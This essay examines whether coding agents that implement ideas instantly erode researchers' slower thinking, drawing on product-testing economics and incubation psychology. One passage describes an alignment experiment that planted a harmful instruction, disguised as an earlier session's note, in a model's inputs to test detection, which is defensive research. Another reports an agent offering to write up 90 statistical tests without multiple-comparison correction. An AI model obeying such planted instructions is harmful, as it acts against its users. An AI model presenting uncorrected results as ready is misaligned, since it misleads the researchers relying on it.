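# Does instant implementation erode the slow thinking behind research insight?

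## The worry, and the terms it uses

Instant implementation means getting a working version or a first result of an idea within minutes or hours, with little human labour. Coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and correct code on their own from a request in ordinary language, have made this possible in much of computational research. Few people dispute the gain in speed. The disagreement is over whether it erodes the slower work researchers used to do while somebody wrote the code, when they framed their question more exactly, dropped poor ideas and learned which questions matter. Much of the concern is about alignment research, the work on making AI systems reliably pursue what people intend, because in that field there is often no test score that can settle whether a result is right.

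A small alignment experiment described in *Deliberate Epistemic Uncertainty*, a post on the forum LessWrong, took roughly a day, including about two hours of the researcher's own time. The researcher suggested to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, that an AI model might behave more openly if it could never be sure whether a conversation was real or a test. Claude Code proposed a simpler version that it could test at once. It planted a harmful instruction among a model's inputs, disguised as a note from an earlier session, and compared how often the model reported the problem with and without a short warning that someone might have altered its inputs. The agent designed the experiment, wrote the code, made 400 runs on two models, had other instances of Claude score the answers, and drafted the post. With the warning, the rate at which the models clearly identified the planted instruction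 rose from 90% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 52% to 82% for GPT-4o.

The post openly states its weak points, including that the scorers knew the hypothesis. But the researcher had originally wanted to test something else, and a simpler version replaced it within hours. That may have been a sensible first step, or the researcher may have lost sight of the more interesting question at that point. The results can't show which.

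Other accounts from 2026 are similar. In February the machine-learning researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos described Claude Code as close to a "magic box" that returns a first answer with almost no human effort, though it still takes a few days of computing (reposted in Willison, 2026). *Agentic Autoresearch for CT Reconstruction* (2026), a July study, compared 26 methods for turning X-ray scans into images, using code written entirely by an agent. The agent added 13 of the methods in two days, and the human's hands-on programming and benchmarking took a matter of hours. The physics-heavy groundwork, however, took many supervised rounds.

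Agents are weaker at the parts of research that have no fixed target. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, August 2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars to answer them. The agents did all the engineering unaided, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Owen and Bye (*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, October 2026) reported that agents trying to invent a training method achieved at most 15% of the gain from a recent human invention they had never seen. Hong (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, November 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee. These limits may not last. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at the evaluation organisation METR (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities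 are improving rapidly*, November 2026) found that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure.

For now, people supply most of the direction. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, the person made most of the decisions about what to do, and the agent made most of the decisions about how to do it. If speed weakens people's thinking about what to do, the agent's skill at implementation will not make up for that.

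### Terms

Five further terms recur throughout the debate. Most come from psychology and design research, and the examples here are invented.

- Incubation: setting a problem aside for a time before returning to it. The incubation effect is any gain in solutions over continuous work. A researcher who cannot explain an odd training curve on Friday leaves it alone and sees the cause on Monday.
- Fixation: staying within the features of an example or first idea without noticing that the search has narrowed. Having seen one lie detector that reads a model's internal activity, a team proposes five more of the same type.
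- Premature commitment: settling on one approach before knowing enough to choose it well. A group builds its benchmark from multiple-choice questions in the first week, then learns in the third month that the behaviour appears only in long conversations.
- Conceptual depth: how well a piece of research defines its question, explains its result and marks out where the result would fail. A finding that a warning raises detection by 30 points has less of it than an account of why the warning works and which models would ignore it.
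- Research taste: the judgement that tells a researcher which questions and approaches are worth pursuing. A good supervisor hears ten proposals and picks the two that deserve a month.

Fixation and premature commitment often occur together, but a person can commit too early with open eyes, whereas fixation by definition goes unnoticed.

### The worry and the hope

The cosmologist Roberto Trotta put the worry in its broadest form in February 2026, in *The indiscriminate adoption of AI threatens the foundations of academia* (Trotta, 2026). The paper begins with a colleague who boasted of doing "in a day what used to take me three months". Trotta accepts that astronomy will need AI to handle the data from new observatories, but argues that handing over deep engagement with scientific questions "will reduce our own scientific sharpness", and that students who skip the uncomfortable process of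 learning to reason will lack the expertise to supervise the agents that replaced it. Trotta's evidence comes from experiments in which people wrote essays or did creativity tasks with a chatbot, and Trotta says only that it "seems plausible" that such findings extend to scientific reasoning and coding. The argument depends heavily on that extension, since writing an essay with a chatbot is very different from directing a coding agent through a research project.

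The fullest statement of the hope is Feng and Liu's *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching* (April 2026). In "vibe researching", a person supplies direction and critical judgement while agents search the literature, run the experiments and draft the text. Feng and Liu write that side hypotheses researchers would once have filed away "can now be tested in an afternoon", and that explorations that would have occupied a student for a semester take a week. Researchers can chase more ideas and leave dead ends sooner. The evidence for this case also comes from other kinds of work. Feng and Liu cite an experiment in which programmers with an AI assistant finished a task 55.8% faster and a field study in which customer-support staff became 14% more productive, and they note that neither measured vibe researching. They also share much of Trotta's worry. If everyone speeds up, they write, institutions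 may simply expect more papers, and a tool that could have deepened research would instead increase its volume.

### Five links in the worry

The worry about a general loss of sharpness is too broad to test, but it can be split into five narrower claims. Any one of them could be true even if the others are false.

One worry is that instant implementation leaves researchers fewer pauses. Writing code used to put days or weeks between an idea and its first result, and in the meantime the researcher did other things. If incubation works, that delay was useful, though nobody had planned it for that purpose. Some waits remain. Papailiopoulos still waits days for the computing to finish, and an agent that works overnight leaves its user a free evening. Much depends on whether people use this time to step back or to start more agents.

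One worry is that researchers plan less before each attempt. *Outrunning your headlights*, an essay by someone who works in bioinformatics, describes this first-hand. Before AI, the effort of building an analysis "forced one to consider whether the analysis made any sense at all". Now an agent proposes an obscure statistical technique, and the user, with no idea what it means, presses Enter because the result might be interesting. Some of the planning also passes to the agent. Karel D'Oosterlinck of OpenAI, whom Willison (2026) also quotes, has the company's coding agent set up one-off experiments and choose many settings that he could not choose himself without much more effort. The essay acknowledges that researchers abused statistics long before agents existed, but it objects to the use of methods so unfamiliar that users have no basis for judging the output.

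One worry is that people will become attached to a first version earlier. Working code and tidy plots can make a rough idea look finished, so people improve it when they ought to replace it. The LessWrong experiment shows how this could start, since the version that got tested was the one the agent could test soonest. Agents show something similar on their own. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours, and neither fundamentally changed its approach afterwards, despite dozens of rounds of critical review by other AI systems. This isn't evidence about human psychology, but a person who delegates a whole project also takes on the agent's early commitments.

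One worry is that researchers will have fewer occasions to drop an idea. A screen is the point at which people compare alternatives and drop most of them. Slow implementation created screens without anyone designing them, because somebody had to decide whether an idea deserved months of a student's time. Feng and Liu say the old filter was simply that a boring idea was not worth six months' work, and they expect it to erode once the same idea takes a weekend. They fear papers that are technically correct but dull, which reviewers find harder to reject than bad ones.

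One of the five claims is that instant implementation gives researchers less practice in using their own judgement. A student who spends weeks rebuilding an existing method learns what can go wrong in it. Feng and Liu write that taste "comes from having seen enough work up close to know what is good". They describe a possible vicious circle in which researchers with weaker foundations supervise agents less well, miss more errors and so come to depend on agents even more. This claim is the hardest of the five to test, because the damage would build up over years and fall mostly on people who never worked any other way.

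### Three claims on the other side

One counter-claim is that fast implementation gives researchers more feedback. They can find out within days that a question leads nowhere, and seeing more results gives them more chances to correct a mistaken belief. This directly opposes the claim about lost screens, because quick attempts remove a screen before the work begins but add one when a poor result comes in. The later screen helps only if the researcher can interpret the result. In *Outrunning your headlights*, the agent reports that 90 of 126 statistical tests were significant, without the correction that so many tests usually require, and offers to start the write-up.

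The second is that researchers try more alternatives. Someone who can run five versions of an experiment has less reason to cling to one, so fixation should weaken. But more attempts need not mean more variety. In August 2026 Anthropic described agents that searched for ways to reduce known faults in AI models. On sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, 98% of the methods the agents proposed used a single published technique. The narrowness did little harm there. In a related trial on an early version of a large model, automated research closed 65% of the gap in safety within 60 hours, against 72% for the version the company released. But Anthropic had picked faults for which fixes could be tested against an objective benchmark, and a narrow search is riskier where no such benchmark exists.

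The last is that agents free time for thought by taking over data cleaning, debugging and the rebuilding of other people's methods. Some of that time goes into checking the agent's work. Barnes (2026), in *Integrating AI Coding Agents Into Scientific Research*, observes that an agent can write thousands of lines of working code in minutes, while validating them may take a person days or weeks. Checking still requires thought, since nobody can verify an analysis without working out what it should do. But a tired researcher with a deadline can skip checking, whereas researchers who wrote their own code had to write it to get a result.

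### How to read the evidence

Experiments on these claims usually report an effect size, written d or g. The first, d, is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread around the average. The second, g, is the same quantity corrected for small samples. For example, if scores on a set of puzzles have a standard deviation of 10 points, and people who took a break average 52.9 while people who worked straight through average 50, then d = 2.9 / 10 = 0.29, which is about the mean incubation effect. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, the average person who took a break outscores about 61% of those who worked straight through, where 50% would mean no difference. A randomly chosen person who took a break outscores a randomly chosen person who didn't about 58% of the time. At d = 0.8,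 which psychologists conventionally call large, the 61% becomes 79%. These figures can't be converted into a forecast about research, because a gain of 0.29 on short puzzles might shrink to nothing over a year-long project or might recur at every decision.

Each kind of evidence has different limits. Theory can identify the conditions under which attempts that take little effort lead to worse choices, but only observation can show whether a given laboratory meets them. Experiments that randomly assign people to take a break, see a prototype or pay for each attempt can establish cause, but they usually use short tasks whose good answers the experimenter already knows. Experiments with AI assistants use tools closer to the ones in question, but follow most participants for only hours or weeks, which is too short for taste to develop or decline. Surveys and first-hand reports cover working researchers,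 but early adopters of agents may already differ from their colleagues, and people are poor judges of the depth of their own thinking. Usage records such as Anthropic's show what people asked for, but not what they considered and rejected before typing. The history of alignment research shows which ideas lasted, though most of it predates capable agents. No study has yet measured how instant implementation affects the conceptual depth of alignment researchers' own work, so any claim about them is an inference from other people, other tasks or earlier tools.

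## What theory predicts when trying an idea becomes cheap

In the 1990s, engineers began to replace some physical prototypes with computer simulations. A car built for a crash test could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while another simulation run cost comparatively little. Management researchers responded with models of how many tests a firm should run, and in what order. The models concern product development, so they apply to research only as far as trying an idea resembles testing a design. They still help separate sensible responses to cheaper testing from changes that need another explanation.

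### The best number of tests

Thomke and Bell (2001), in *Sequential Testing in Product Development*, treat a test as an activity that produces information about problems in a design. Each test costs money, but a problem also costs more to fix the later the team finds it. Al Kindi and Abbas (2010), in *Sequential testing decisions in product development*, apply the same trade-off to reliability tests. In the simple form of Thomke and Bell's model, the best number of tests is the square root of the avoidable cost divided by the cost of one test:

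n = √(A / c)

Here A is the avoidable cost, roughly the redesign cost that finding problems earlier could prevent, and c is the cost of one test. Suppose A is 10,000. If a test costs 100, the team should run 10 tests and spend 1,000. If the cost falls to 1, the team should run 100 tests and spend 100.

The square root comes from balancing two costs. Running n tests costs nc and leaves A/n of the avoidable cost. The total, nc + A/n, is lowest when the two parts are equal, at n = √(A/c). If a team kept running its old 10 tests after the price fell, it would spend 10 on tests and 1,000 on late repairs, about five times the 200 it would spend in total with 100 tests. A researcher who runs many more experiments after getting a coding agent may therefore be responding correctly to the lower cost per test, so the number of experiments alone is not evidence that thinking has suffered.

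The calculation changes if the agent removes only part of the effort. Suppose that 90 of the original 100 units of effort per test went on writing code and 10 on working out what the result meant. If an agent does all the coding, the effort per test falls to 10 and the best number of tests rises to about 32. The total effort spent on interpretation should rise from 100 to about 320. A researcher who triples the number of experiments but spends no more time understanding them is not following the formula. Barnes's point about slow validation suggests that the effort left to the researcher may be large.

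The best plan also depends on how the tests relate to one another. Thomke and Bell found that when each test refines the one before, managers should put their budget into a few high-fidelity tests, which closely match real conditions. When tests find problems independently, a larger number of rougher tests may work better. Suppose an alignment team could have an agent try a new lie detector on either fifty rewordings of one set of questions or five quite different situations in which a model might lie. The team would probably learn more from the five situations, because the fifty rewordings overlap so much.

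### Many at once, or one at a time

*Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives* (Loch, Terwiesch and Thomke, 1999) considers a team that must find the best of several candidate designs. Parallel tests are planned in advance and run at the same time, so they finish sooner. With serial tests, the team can use each result to choose the next test and can stop once it finds the best design. The choice depends on how the cost of a test compares with the cost of waiting for its result.

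If ten candidates are equally likely to be the best, testing them all together takes ten tests and one wait, while testing them one at a time takes an average of 5.5 of each. If a test costs 100 and a wait costs 10, the serial plan is cheaper, at 605 against 1,010. If the cost of a test falls to 1 and a wait still costs 10, the parallel plan is cheaper, at 20 against 60.5. But if the cost of a wait also falls, to 0.1, the serial plan is cheaper again, at 6.05 against 10.1. Loch and colleagues call this last pattern "fast-sequential". Drug companies moved toward parallel testing when new chemistry made compounds cheap to produce and test, going from perhaps 5 or 10 compounds in a round to hundreds or thousands.

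Coding agents have reduced both the effort of trying an idea and the wait for a result, though not equally everywhere. In Papailiopoulos's account, the human effort has almost vanished but the computing still takes days, so a researcher does well to launch many versions together. Where results come back in minutes, it is better to try one version, look at the result and then choose the next. Starting ten agents at once in that case saves very little time, and the researcher can't learn from one attempt before starting the next.

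The published version of *Parallel and Sequential Testing of Design Alternatives* (2001) concludes that noise or simulated test conditions make parallel testing less attractive. The 1999 working paper concluded the opposite, so this prediction deserves less confidence than the others.

Loch and colleagues build on the economist Martin Weitzman's rule for search, which is to look first where the effort required, divided by the chance of success, is lowest. This rule can favour starting with the easy version of an idea. An experiment that takes one day and has a 5% chance of success scores 20, while one that takes ten days and has a 30% chance scores 33, so the one-day experiment goes first. This is a fair defence of the LessWrong researcher who accepted the agent's simpler test. But under the rule, the researcher must still run the harder experiment if the easy one fails, and the rule applies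 only if both experiments test for the same thing.

The model treats delay only as a cost, so it exaggerates the benefit of speed if setting a problem aside helps people solve it. But it also leaves out a benefit of speed, because it holds the quality of the final design constant. Loch and colleagues note that cheaper and faster iteration can lead teams to novel concepts that they could not reasonably have tested before.

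### Cost as a filter

So far we have taken the candidate ideas as given and considered only how to test them. High costs also affect which ideas people pursue. As a hypothetical illustration, imagine 100 ideas whose values are spread evenly between 0 and 100. A researcher knows each idea's value and finishes it only if that value exceeds the cost of carrying it out.

| | Cost of 60 per idea | Cost of 10 per idea |
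|---|---|---|
| Ideas finished | 40 | 90 |
| Mean value of finished ideas | 80 | 55 |
| Total value of finished ideas | 3,200 | 4,950 |
| Total cost | 2,400 | 900 |
| Net gain per idea considered | 8 | 40.5 |

The mean value of finished work falls by almost a third because 50 weaker ideas, with values between 10 and 60, have joined the original 40. None of the original ideas has lost any value, and nobody has become a worse thinker. A drop in the average quality of papers after coding agents arrived would therefore not show that the agents had damaged anyone's judgement. The researcher gains from every extra idea, and so does anyone who can use the extra results without having to search for them.

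Readers can lose, however. Suppose they have time for only 40 papers. When ideas took more work to try, only 40 papers appeared, and readers got a total value of 3,200 from them. Now 90 appear, and readers who choose 40 at random get 2,200. If they could recognise the best 40 they would lose nothing, so the loss depends on how well they can sort papers before reading them. Sorting may be getting harder. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) describes how good presentation becomes a less useful sign of which manuscripts deserve attention when polish takes little effort.

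The extra volume is visible at the preprint server arXiv, which received 20,569 submissions in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026 (Boboris, 2026). Boboris's *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* reported these figures and announced a limit of two new submissions per person per month. It says that before AI there was a "practical limit" to how fast people could produce papers. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported a new record of 42,152 in October, the first month of the limit. The biologist Prachee Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv's policy restores a ceiling that AI had lifted, and that the pace of science now depends on how much time volunteer moderators have. Neither argument depends on whether individual researchers think less deeply, and the submission counts can't show whether they do.

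Two economic models from October 2026 examine who loses. In *AI-Augmented Research* (Kuhle, 2026), readers ignore a paper, check it or trust it, depending on the author's reputation, defined as the probability that the author's work is correct. Suppose a correct result is worth 1 to a reader and a wrong one does damage of 2. If checking uses attention worth 0.3, readers ignore authors below 30%, trust those from 85% upwards and check the rest. As papers multiply, attention becomes scarcer and therefore more valuable. Once the attention needed for a check is worth 0.6, readers check only authors between 60% and 70%. They ignore unknown authors and trust established ones without checking. The result reverses if the effort of checking falls proportionally faster than the effort of writing.

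Achim (2026), in *The Verification Bottleneck*, studies editors who cannot see quality directly and so rely partly on how ambitious a submission looks. When ambitious-looking work becomes easier to produce, weaker researchers can imitate stronger ones, and beyond some point the amount of verified knowledge stops growing and may fall. It does not fall if editors can observe quality. Even when it does fall, society may still benefit overall because research takes fewer resources to produce. Alignment research has few decisive test scores, so it seems closer to the case where editors cannot see quality directly. AI reviewers might help, but *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026) finds that faster technical checks may not shorten review if easier production also brings in more borderline papers that those checks cannot screen out.

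When submissions are limited, making manuscripts easier to produce can raise the quality of those submitted. Lawford (2026), in *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*, considers authors who can rank their own manuscripts and may submit only a fixed number. If manuscript values are spread evenly from 0 to 100, an author who submits the best two of four can expect them to average 70. Picking the best two of ten raises this to about 86. Readers in this illustration would therefore benefit from easier production, provided authors did the sorting.

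### Asking the right question, and judging the answer in advance

These calculations assume that a test measures what matters. If it doesn't, the case for running many tests is much weaker. In Thomke and Bell's formula, A includes only the costs that a test can help avoid. Suppose a cheap benchmark can help avoid only a hundredth of the 10,000, however often it is run. Then A is 100, and at a cost of 1 per test, the best number of tests drops from 100 to 10.

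Drug discovery gives reason to take this seriously. *When Quality Beats Quantity* (Scannell and Bosley, 2016) reports that the inflation-adjusted cost of research and development per new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010, despite large scientific and technical gains. Drugs also became more likely to fail in clinical development than they were in the 1970s. Scannell and Bosley argue that either strong opposing forces reversed the gains or many of the gains were illusory. The figures alone don't establish which explanation is right, but they show that an industry can test far more candidates without getting cheaper results. In alignment research, a test on a simulated threat may be a poor predictor of how a system behaves in real use, and repeating the test a thousand times would not make it a better one.

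In the filter model, researchers also know what an idea is worth before they try it. Real researchers are poor at judging this in absolute terms. Lawford cites a survey at a large computer science conference in which authors' median estimate of their chance of acceptance was 70%, when the actual rate was about 25%. Researchers are better at comparisons. At another conference, authors' rankings of their own papers predicted later citations better than reviewers' scores did. Both findings concern finished papers, and ranking half-formed ideas is presumably harder.

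Poor judgement does less harm when ideas take little effort to try. Suppose the researcher in the illustration overrates every idea by 30 points. If trying an idea takes 60 units of effort, the net gain per idea falls from 8 to 3.5, because so many finished ideas are not worth the effort. If it takes 10 units, the net gain falls only from 40.5 to 40. This is a strong argument for fast implementation in an overconfident field.

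### By-products of thinking

The same arithmetic explains why people might stop thinking ideas through. Suppose that careful thought reveals an idea's value exactly, and that without it all ideas look alike, with an average value of 50. If trying an idea uses up 60 points, a researcher who cannot tell good ideas from bad should try none, so careful thought adds the full 8 points per idea. If it uses up only 10, the researcher can try everything and gain an average of 40 points per idea, and careful thought adds only half a point. If thinking an idea through takes effort worth 1 point, it is worthwhile in the first case but not in the second. Psychologists have tested in the laboratory whether people plan less when moves are easy to make.

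If thinking about an idea produces only a decision about that idea, skipping the thinking is the right choice and the worry has no basis. The worry is justified only if thinking also gives the researcher something that lasts beyond the decision, such as a clearer understanding of the problem or better research taste. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) sets out a formal version of this argument, with a doctor as the example. Working through a difficult diagnosis helps the patient and, as a by-product, adds a little to medicine's shared knowledge. An AI system that supplies the diagnosis helps the patient without adding to that knowledge.

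Adding a later benefit from thinking to the illustration separates a mild worry, that researchers now think too little, from a severe one, that they are worse off than before. Let b be the later benefit from thinking one idea through. When an attempt uses 10 points, the researcher skips the thinking and saves half a point, which is a mistake if b is greater than 0.5. It would be surprising if careful thought about research never produced that much. But for the researcher to have been better off when an attempt used 60 points, b would have to exceed 33, since the total was 8 − 1 + b then and is 40 now. So it is quite possible that researchers now think too little and are still much better off than before. They would do better still if they kept the speed and brought back some of the thinking.

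Even a sensible researcher may not go on thinking for the sake of the benefit b, because it arrives late, perhaps years after the decision that produced it, and some of it goes to students and colleagues instead. b could be far larger for a student with little taste yet than for a senior researcher, because whatever the student learns improves every later choice of question.

Researchers also learn from attempts, and one who finishes 90 projects gets more feedback than one who finishes 40. The worry therefore also depends on the assumption that researchers learn something from thinking before an attempt that they wouldn't learn from seeing the result. This seems most plausible where results are misleading or hard to interpret, as they often are in alignment research. Where an experiment gives a clear result, researchers could easily learn more from the extra attempts than from the thinking.

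*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* describes a model in which shared knowledge collapses only if people sharply reduce their effort once AI meets their immediate needs. Professional norms, curiosity or institutional duties can lead people to keep up the effort even when it is no longer worth it for the decision at hand. Alignment researchers may have more of this motivation than most, since many chose the field because they care about the answer, but nobody has measured b or how these researchers respond when ideas become easier to try.

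## Experiments on setting a problem aside

In the models of product testing, waiting is only a disadvantage. Psychologists have spent decades testing whether it can also help, by interrupting people in the middle of a problem and seeing how they do when they return. The idea is older than these experiments. The mathematician Henri Poincaré wrote that an answer came to him as he stepped onto an omnibus, thinking of something else, and in 1926 Graham Wallas made "incubation" one of four stages of creative thought. Anecdotes like Poincaré's are poor evidence. In *Incubation and Intuition in Creative Problem Solving*, Gilhooly (2016) points out that Poincaré was recalling episodes from nearly 30 years earlier, and that the famous accounts of Coleridge composing *Kubla Khan* in a dream and Kekulé dreaming the structure of benzene have turned out to be false.

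### The standard experiment

The experimenter gives everyone the same problem and splits them into two groups. One group might work for 10 minutes, spend 10 minutes on something unrelated, and then return to the problem for another 10. The other group works for 20 minutes without stopping, so both groups spend the same time on the problem. Any advantage for the group that took the break is the incubation effect. Psychologists call this design delayed incubation because the break comes after some work. In the newer immediate version, people read the problem, do the unrelated task, and only then start work.

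The experiments mostly use two types of problem. An insight problem has one answer, which is hard to see until the solver looks at the problem differently. In an example that Gilhooly describes, a parallelogram lies over a square, and the solver has to find the sum of their areas. This is awkward to do directly, but a solver who sees the figure as two equal right-angled triangles can slide them together into a rectangle and get the area at once. A divergent task has many possible answers. In the most common one, participants list as many unusual uses as they can for an everyday object such as a brick, and experimenters score the answers for number and originality.

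The standard experiment gives everyone the same working time, so people who take a break need more time overall, 30 minutes against 20 in the example above. It therefore shows whether adding a break helps, but not whether a break helps more than spending the same minutes on the problem. The second comparison is closer to the choice a researcher with a coding agent faces, because skipping a wait frees up that time. *Exposure to Ideas, Evaluation Apprehension, and Incubation Intervals in Collaborative Idea Generation* describes an experiment on written brainstorming that held total time equal instead. Everyone had 36 minutes. One group worked throughout, another rested for six minutes in the middle, and a third took two three-minute rests. The people who had rested produced more ideas over the last ten minutes. However, they had also worked for six minutes less, and a count from the last ten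 minutes can't show whether they made up the difference.

### How large the effect is

The most cited summary is Sio and Ormerod's (2009) meta-analysis, *Does incubation enhance problem solving?*, which pooled 117 studies and found a mean effect of d = 0.29. At that size, a randomly chosen person who took a break would do better than a randomly chosen person who didn't about 58% of the time. The effect was larger for divergent tasks, at about 0.65, which corresponds to about 68% of the time.

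Two other results are relevant to coding agents. People who worked on the problem for longer before the break gained more from it, and a demanding activity during the break reduced the gain. On verbal insight problems, people did better after a light task than after rest, which Sio and Ormerod call surprising.

A later meta-analysis is consistent with the main finding but not with all of the detail. Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Exploration of impact of incubation on creativity*, pooled 195 effects from 52 studies of creative tasks and found a mean effect of 0.393 (95% confidence interval 0.253 to 0.533). The size of the effect depended on the type of cue people saw, but not on how mentally demanding the break was. If this is right, it matters less whether people spend a break on a crossword or on difficult work.

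Both averages could be too high, because experiments that find an effect are easier to publish than those that don't, and small studies with lucky results then raise the averages. The large replications described below give some reason to suspect this. Still, breaks seem to help on average, at least with problems that fit into a laboratory session.

The length of the break seems to matter less than one might expect, within the narrow range that experimenters have tried. In the study with the square and the parallelogram, people worked until they felt stuck, then took a break of 4 or 12 minutes. Both breaks helped, but the longer one helped no more. Some reviews suggest that about 15 minutes is enough and that a much longer break can make performance worse. These comparisons cover only breaks of minutes, so they can't show what a researcher gains from leaving a question alone for a week.

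It is also unclear which type of task research resembles. Listing possible explanations for a model's odd behaviour looks like a divergent task, while finding the true one looks more like an insight problem. The larger effect comes from divergent tasks, such as listing uses for a brick, in which almost no answer is wrong. But most of a researcher's explanations for an odd result are false, so having more of them is useful only if the researcher can also test them or rule them out.

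### Why a break might help

The reason breaks help matters here because different explanations imply that people need different kinds of breaks. The simplest explanation is that a tired person recovers by resting and then does better. Some of the earliest writers on incubation, including the physicist Hermann von Helmholtz, thought this was the full explanation. Kaplan and Davidson (1989), in *Hatching a Theory of Incubation Effects*, accept fatigue as part of it. But fatigue can't easily explain the whole effect if a light task sometimes helps more than resting does.

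People may also keep thinking about the problem during the break. Kaplan and Davidson quote a scientist, J. E. Teeple, who had an apparent revelation while reading a detective story on a train, then realised that he had been staring at the same page for about 45 minutes. He had been working on the problem the whole time and had nearly forgotten doing so. If this were the usual explanation, people would do worse on whatever task filled the break, because it would get only part of their attention. Gilhooly and colleagues tested this by having some people solve anagrams or rotate shapes in their heads during a break, while others did only those tasks. The people on a break did no worse. Scores on the two tasks were also slightly positively correlated, averaging 0.11, whereas this explanation predicts a negative correlation.

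Gilhooly concludes that it is safe to rule out conscious work on the problem during a break. That may be fair for a break of a few minutes spent solving anagrams. It would be implausible for a researcher who spends three weeks building an experiment, since they surely think about the question in the shower and on the way home.

Another explanation is that people keep returning to a wrong approach until they forget it. In one experiment that Gilhooly reviews, people attempted word problems accompanied by misleading cues, then took breaks of different lengths. After longer breaks they were more likely to have forgotten the cues, and those who had forgotten them were more likely to find the answer. In a variant of this explanation, switching attention is enough, without any forgetting. The study with the square and the parallelogram supports the variant, because neither the length of the break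 nor the difficulty of the activity made any difference. This account of incubation is the most closely tied to fixation, which psychologists have also studied by showing people examples before they begin.

A break may also help by exposing people to cues they would not have met at their desks, as in the story of Archimedes in his bath. Having already struggled with the problem, they are better prepared to notice something relevant. Kaplan and Davidson cite experiments in which hints and incidental cues helped people solve problems, sometimes even when the solver could not remember the hint afterwards.

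The most disputed explanation is unconscious work, the idea that the mind makes progress on a problem while attention is elsewhere. The main argument for it comes from breaks taken immediately after reading the problem. By then people have had little time to settle on a wrong approach or get tired, so neither forgetting nor recovery should help. Yet when Gilhooly and colleagues asked people for unusual uses of an object, those who took an immediate break did better than those who took a delayed one, and both groups did better than people who had no break.

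Another experiment varied what people did during an immediate break. Those with a verbal problem gained more from rotating shapes, and those with a spatial problem gained more from anagrams. If the gain came from forgetting, a similar activity should have helped more, because it would interfere more with the memory of the wrong approach. If the gain came from unconscious work on the problem, a similar activity should have interfered with that work and helped less, as it did. This is neat evidence, but the results Gilhooly reviews came largely from his own laboratory, and a person can form a first idea within seconds of reading a question about bricks.

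The two sides of the debate over "unconscious work" disagree less than the term suggests. Gilhooly argues that nobody can multiply 364 by 279 unconsciously in the way they do it consciously, because each step depends on holding the previous result in mind. He proposes instead that thinking about a problem makes related ideas more active in memory, that this activity spreads along associations, and that an idea sometimes becomes active enough to enter awareness. Kaplan and Davidson reject step-by-step unconscious problem-solving, but they too accept that ideas in memory can become more or less active without anyone noticing.

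Either way, the process could bring a forgotten result or an unexpected analogy to mind. A researcher could not use it to design a control condition or to follow a chain of argument and see where it fails, and much of the slow thinking at issue is of that type. Gilhooly says that his account fits small problems that draw on existing knowledge, and that larger, real-life problems need further work.

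### Claims that failed in larger tests

The psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues made the boldest claim for unconscious work, proposing that people make difficult decisions better if they stop deliberating and do something else. In a typical experiment, people read a list of facts about several cars or flats, then choose the best one after either thinking about the choice or being distracted for a few minutes. In a meta-analysis of 92 decision studies, distraction had a small average benefit (g = 0.224).

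*On making the right choice* combined a newer meta-analysis with a replication on 399 people, under the conditions that supporters considered most favourable to distraction. The replication found no advantage for distraction, and in the meta-analysis the earlier successes came only from studies with small samples. There is therefore no good reason to tell a researcher to stop thinking about a difficult choice and wait for an answer. These results are weaker evidence against incubation in general, because most incubation experiments let people think first and return to the problem afterwards. Even Ritter and Dijksterhuis (2014), in *Creativity*, acknowledged that the known influences on incubation could not show whether unconscious processes caused it or people merely benefited from the distraction.

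A related claim concerns mind wandering, when a person's thoughts drift from what they are doing. In *Inspired by distraction* (2012), Benjamin Baird and colleagues asked people to think of unusual uses for objects, then gave each person a demanding task, an easy task, a rest or no break before having them try again. Only the people given the easy task improved substantially, and their minds had wandered more than those of people given the demanding task. The paper had been cited more than 900 times by 2021.

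It hasn't held up well. In *What are the benefits of mind wandering to creativity?*, Murray, Liang and colleagues report two preregistered studies with 443 people in all, having published their plans before collecting data. In both studies, some people did an easy number task and others a demanding version. Participants occasionally answered on-screen questions about what they had just been thinking.

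The demanding task reduced mind wandering, as planned. In the first study, people reported mind wandering 39% of the times they were asked during the easy task and 18% during the demanding one. Their later answers about bricks were almost equally creative, averaging 2.53 after the easy task and 2.48 after the demanding one on a scale from 1 to 5. In the second study, people made a first attempt before the break, as in the original experiment. The gap in mind wandering was even wider, at 44% against 13%, but people who had done the easy task scored very slightly lower on their second attempt, at 2.48 against 2.51.

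These studies don't rule out a small benefit. The first found a difference of d = 0.12, with a confidence interval from −0.17 to 0.41, which includes the average effect size for incubation. Neither study had a group with no break, so neither tests whether breaks help. They count against the idea that people need an easy, dreamy break rather than a busy one.

Other results are mixed. Teng and Lien, in *Propensity or diversity?*, included a group with no break. People who did an easy task during the break did no better than that group. People who did a breathing exercise did better than those with the easy task, although their minds wandered less. Du, Gordon and Tolmie (2025), in *The Role of Mind Wandering During Incubation*, tested 85 people and found no link between mind wandering and the number or originality of the uses they thought of. People listed more uses after the break, but everyone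 took one, so some of the improvement may have come from having a second try.

In *Mind wandering simultaneously prolongs reactions and promotes creative incubation*, Leszczynski, Chaieb and colleagues (2017) found that people whose minds wandered more during a break later solved more word puzzles. In a preregistered study, *Mind wandering during creative incubation predicts increases in creative performance*, McDaniel, Habibi and Kaplan (2025) found a similar pattern for a writing task. Both findings are correlations, and people whose minds wander easily may differ in other ways that affect how they solve puzzles or write.

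Jonathan Schooler, who worked on the 2012 experiment, now treats the matter as open. *The Costs and Benefits of Mind-Wandering*, a 2026 review by Shelat and Schooler, lists creativity among the "large and mixed literatures" it leaves out, and its section on benefits covers memory, learning and other subjects.

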